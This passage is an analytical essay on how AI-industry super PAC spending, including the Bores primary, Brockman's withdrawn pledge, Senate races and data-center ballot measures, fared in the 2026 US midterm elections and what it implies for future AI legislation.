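The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One of the nine candidates, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The law, signed by Governor Hochul in December 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Leading the Future, which opposes such state laws, chose Bores as its first target.

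It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42 per cent of their spending on primaries nationwide. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores used the attacks in his own campaign. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes a "populist, progressive and tech-savvy message", in which he presented himself as willing to stand up to the people who wanted Congress to do nothing. Leading the Future attacked him over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. The attack was odd because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the group's donors, but it suited an electorate that disliked Trump's deportations. Bores replied that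 he had left Palantir because of that work.

He finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Almost twice as much money came in on his side as Leading the Future spent against him, so the group's spending doesn't easily explain his loss, though attacks may persuade people more than praise does.

A more ordinary explanation is that Lasher was a strong candidate. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who wanted Lasher to succeed him, and he campaigned on AI safety too. Voters who worried about AI could choose either man, so we can infer very little from their choice about what they thought of AI.

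Public First's help may also have been a liability. A voter who disliked AI money could reasonably have been put off by $15 million from a network backed by Anthropic. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask Democrats in the district whether they knew who was paying for the advertisements and whether it affected their vote.

Leading the Future's spending helped to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another, so it achieved little if the aim was a friendlier member of Congress. The group may instead have wanted to deter legislators in other states from sponsoring similar laws. They now know that doing so could bring $8 million of attacks, and the threat works even if the attacks do not change many votes. Bores himself thought the money had raised AI's profile as a political issue, he told the Intercept.

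### The industry's retreat

The strongest evidence that AI money had become a liability comes from the donors. On 30 September, two weeks after Sanders asked company heads to stop funding super PACs, the *New York Times* reported that Brockman would not pay the second half of his pledge. The decision followed an intense backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had told staff the donations were "so much of a distraction". Leading the Future took in no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

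The network also began to spend more cautiously. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to close general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

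Fear of harming its allies would explain this caution, but so would ordinary strategy. A super PAC can gain allies in Congress for less money in safe seats, where it knows who will win. Leading the Future says it is saving for 2028. That explanation accounts for its spending, but not for Brockman's change of mind or a quarter without donations.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI money became a prominent issue in the South Carolina Senate race. The Republican, Darline Graham, had taken over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the nickname. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting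 the most AI money in the midterms*, describes a television advertisement in which another group said that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

AI money can give an opponent a slogan, but it is less clear whether it cost Graham the seat. She lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024. But the Republican senator Roger Marshall also lost in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 supporting him. One of their advertisements warned Kansans that politicians like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". AI still played some part in that race, since Tomorrow Together campaigned against Marshall, but Republicans were clearly losing conservative states with or without millions from the industry.

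The same is true of the other contests. The table counts candidates the two big networks backed at some point in the year, in the races Gage and Sataua name. It leaves out most safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won | All who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 13 |

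Public First looks more successful than Leading the Future only because it backed more Democrats. Every Democrat in the table won and nearly every Republican lost, whichever network paid for the advertisements. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won by five points. The 13 candidates ran in only 12 races, too few to rule out a modest effect of AI money, but any effect was much smaller than that of party.

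A swing to the Democrats cannot explain Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles, because he was a Democratic congressman who lost to a challenger from the left. Guardrails Alliance had campaigned against Gomez, and In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* describes the race as a rejection of a "pro-tech Democrat". But a left-wing challenger had come within three points of beating him in 2022, before AI was an issue in the district. AI may have decided the race, or Gomez may have lost because he had been vulnerable for years.

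Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the campaign group Make the Road Action make the boldest case for the claim in that article. They write that rejecting Big Tech's money helped candidates win, and that about half the members of Congress who took money from Palantir lost. That is a much higher rate than among House Republicans as a whole, roughly one in five of whom were replaced by Democrats as the party gained more than 40 seats. However, donors tend to give most to members in close races, who need the money and are also the most likely to lose in a bad year. Llerena and Oshiro also cite Michigan's Tom Barrett, a Republican who lost after voting to stop states from regulating AI. But the House's main vote on that was on Trump's whole tax and spending bill, so opponents had many other reasons to hold it against him.

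Their organisation knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors. In Reading and Hazleton, Pennsylvania towns where many working-class Latino voters had supported Trump, its canvassers heard growing concern about electricity bills and data centers. More than 77 per cent of the voters they surveyed in the area were worried about the growth of data centers. The canvass was not a random sample, but these are the voters who would have to change parties for anger at AI to produce a realignment.

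Commentators disagreed about how much AI mattered to the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, far more than one would expect from polls that let people name their own concerns. But voters can call many things a major factor, and a lifelong Democrat angry about data centers would have voted for the Democrat anyway. It would have been better to ask voters whether AI changed whom they voted for.

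### Why a super PAC's win rate says little

Both sides used lists of wins and losses to claim influence or to deny it to their opponents. Gage credits the two populist groups with winning "11 for 11" against their targets, but warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The count is also one too high, because Ohio senator Jon Husted was on both groups' lists. The groups opposed ten different people, nine of them Republicans.

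A super PAC can produce a high win rate whenever it wants one. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, explains how cryptocurrency groups give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to earn their gratitude and partly to improve the groups' own records. In 2024 one such group endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 27 had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance. Without changing one vote, it can expect

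20 × 0.95 = 19 wins

A fair test would compare the number of wins with the number forecasters expected before the money arrived. If each of the 20 candidates had started with an even chance of winning, 19 wins would be remarkable.

A low win rate can also mislead. White found that crypto and AI super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on those nine, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown beat Husted. At most about $11 million went to the other eight races, so the total is much better evidence about crypto than about AI.

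In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. If this pattern held in 2026, Leading the Future lost little by holding back in the autumn, and its earlier spending on primaries is more likely to have mattered.

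Influence also continues after the election, and a win rate doesn't measure it. Most of the network's general-election money went to candidates in safe seats, who will now vote on AI laws. They may feel grateful to the network, or fear that it will fund a primary challenger if they disappoint it.

### Ballot measures

Local votes on data centers were much clearer than the results for candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states went against the industry. Nearly 20 of them were in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centers that want tax breaks.

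Ballot measures carry no party label, so the national swing to the Democrats explains these results far less well than it explains Graham's defeat. Many of the places that voted are conservative. These votes are therefore the best electoral evidence that people on the left and right agree about data centers, at least where they live. Still, 40 out of 41 exaggerates how hostile the country is as a whole. A measure usually reaches the ballot because local opponents have already organised, so places where people welcome a data center, or don't care, rarely hold a vote.

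None of the measures dealt with campaign donations. They show that approving a data center is risky for a county official, but not that voters would punish a member of Congress for accepting help from OpenAI's president. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) treats data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" as three losers of the same election, though the votes support him best on data centers.

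### Whether politicians changed their behaviour

Many Democrats had begun to change their position before the elections. Merchant cites a Semafor analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races for federal office and governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centers. That is a large change for a party whose leaders seemed reluctant in September, though candidates in individual states may have been ahead of them all along. Two possible Democratic presidential candidates, Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had become less enthusiastic about data centers by the spring. Shakir said they had "underestimated the public anger".

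Husted also changed his position. He welcomed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act on household energy costs. Groups critical of AI spent more against him than against anyone else, and he lost. Other Republicans may conclude that they should change their positions earlier, or that doing so won't help them.

Refusing AI money is less common and harder to define. A candidate can turn down donations from executives, but super PACs can advertise without the candidate's permission. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Scott Brown dealt with this problem by agreeing that whenever an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. Outside groups mostly stayed off the air. The agreement worked because both candidates signed it.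 A Democrat who made the same promise alone would leave the other side's super PACs free to attack.

The evidence from Washington so far is mostly advice and predictions, because the new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, admitted that his party had lost the argument and, in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026), advised it to put Trump's AI accord into law so that it could win on AI safety by 2028. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim expects a law within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less. Goldman Sachs was already warning investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American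 data center capacity.

Hashim's forecast depends on how many Republicans a bill would need. On the morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, the number of Republicans needed would be

- to pass a bill: 60 − 56 = 4
- to override a veto: 67 − 56 = 11

Before the election those figures were 13 and 20. An override would also need about 29 House Republicans, since two-thirds of the House is 290 members.

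The election therefore made a strong AI law more likely but less dependent on the alliance between Sanders and Bannon. If Trump is willing to sign, Democrats could pass a law with four Republican senators and very little help from the populist right. If he isn't, they will need many more Republicans to override his veto, and Bannon's influence over Republican voters will matter again. Few Republicans in Congress start out agreeing with the Democrats. On *Newsweek*'s scale from 1 (sceptical of data centers) to 5 (enthusiastic), Republican members averaged 3.64 before the election and Democrats 1.97, even though most Republican voters oppose a data center in their own community.
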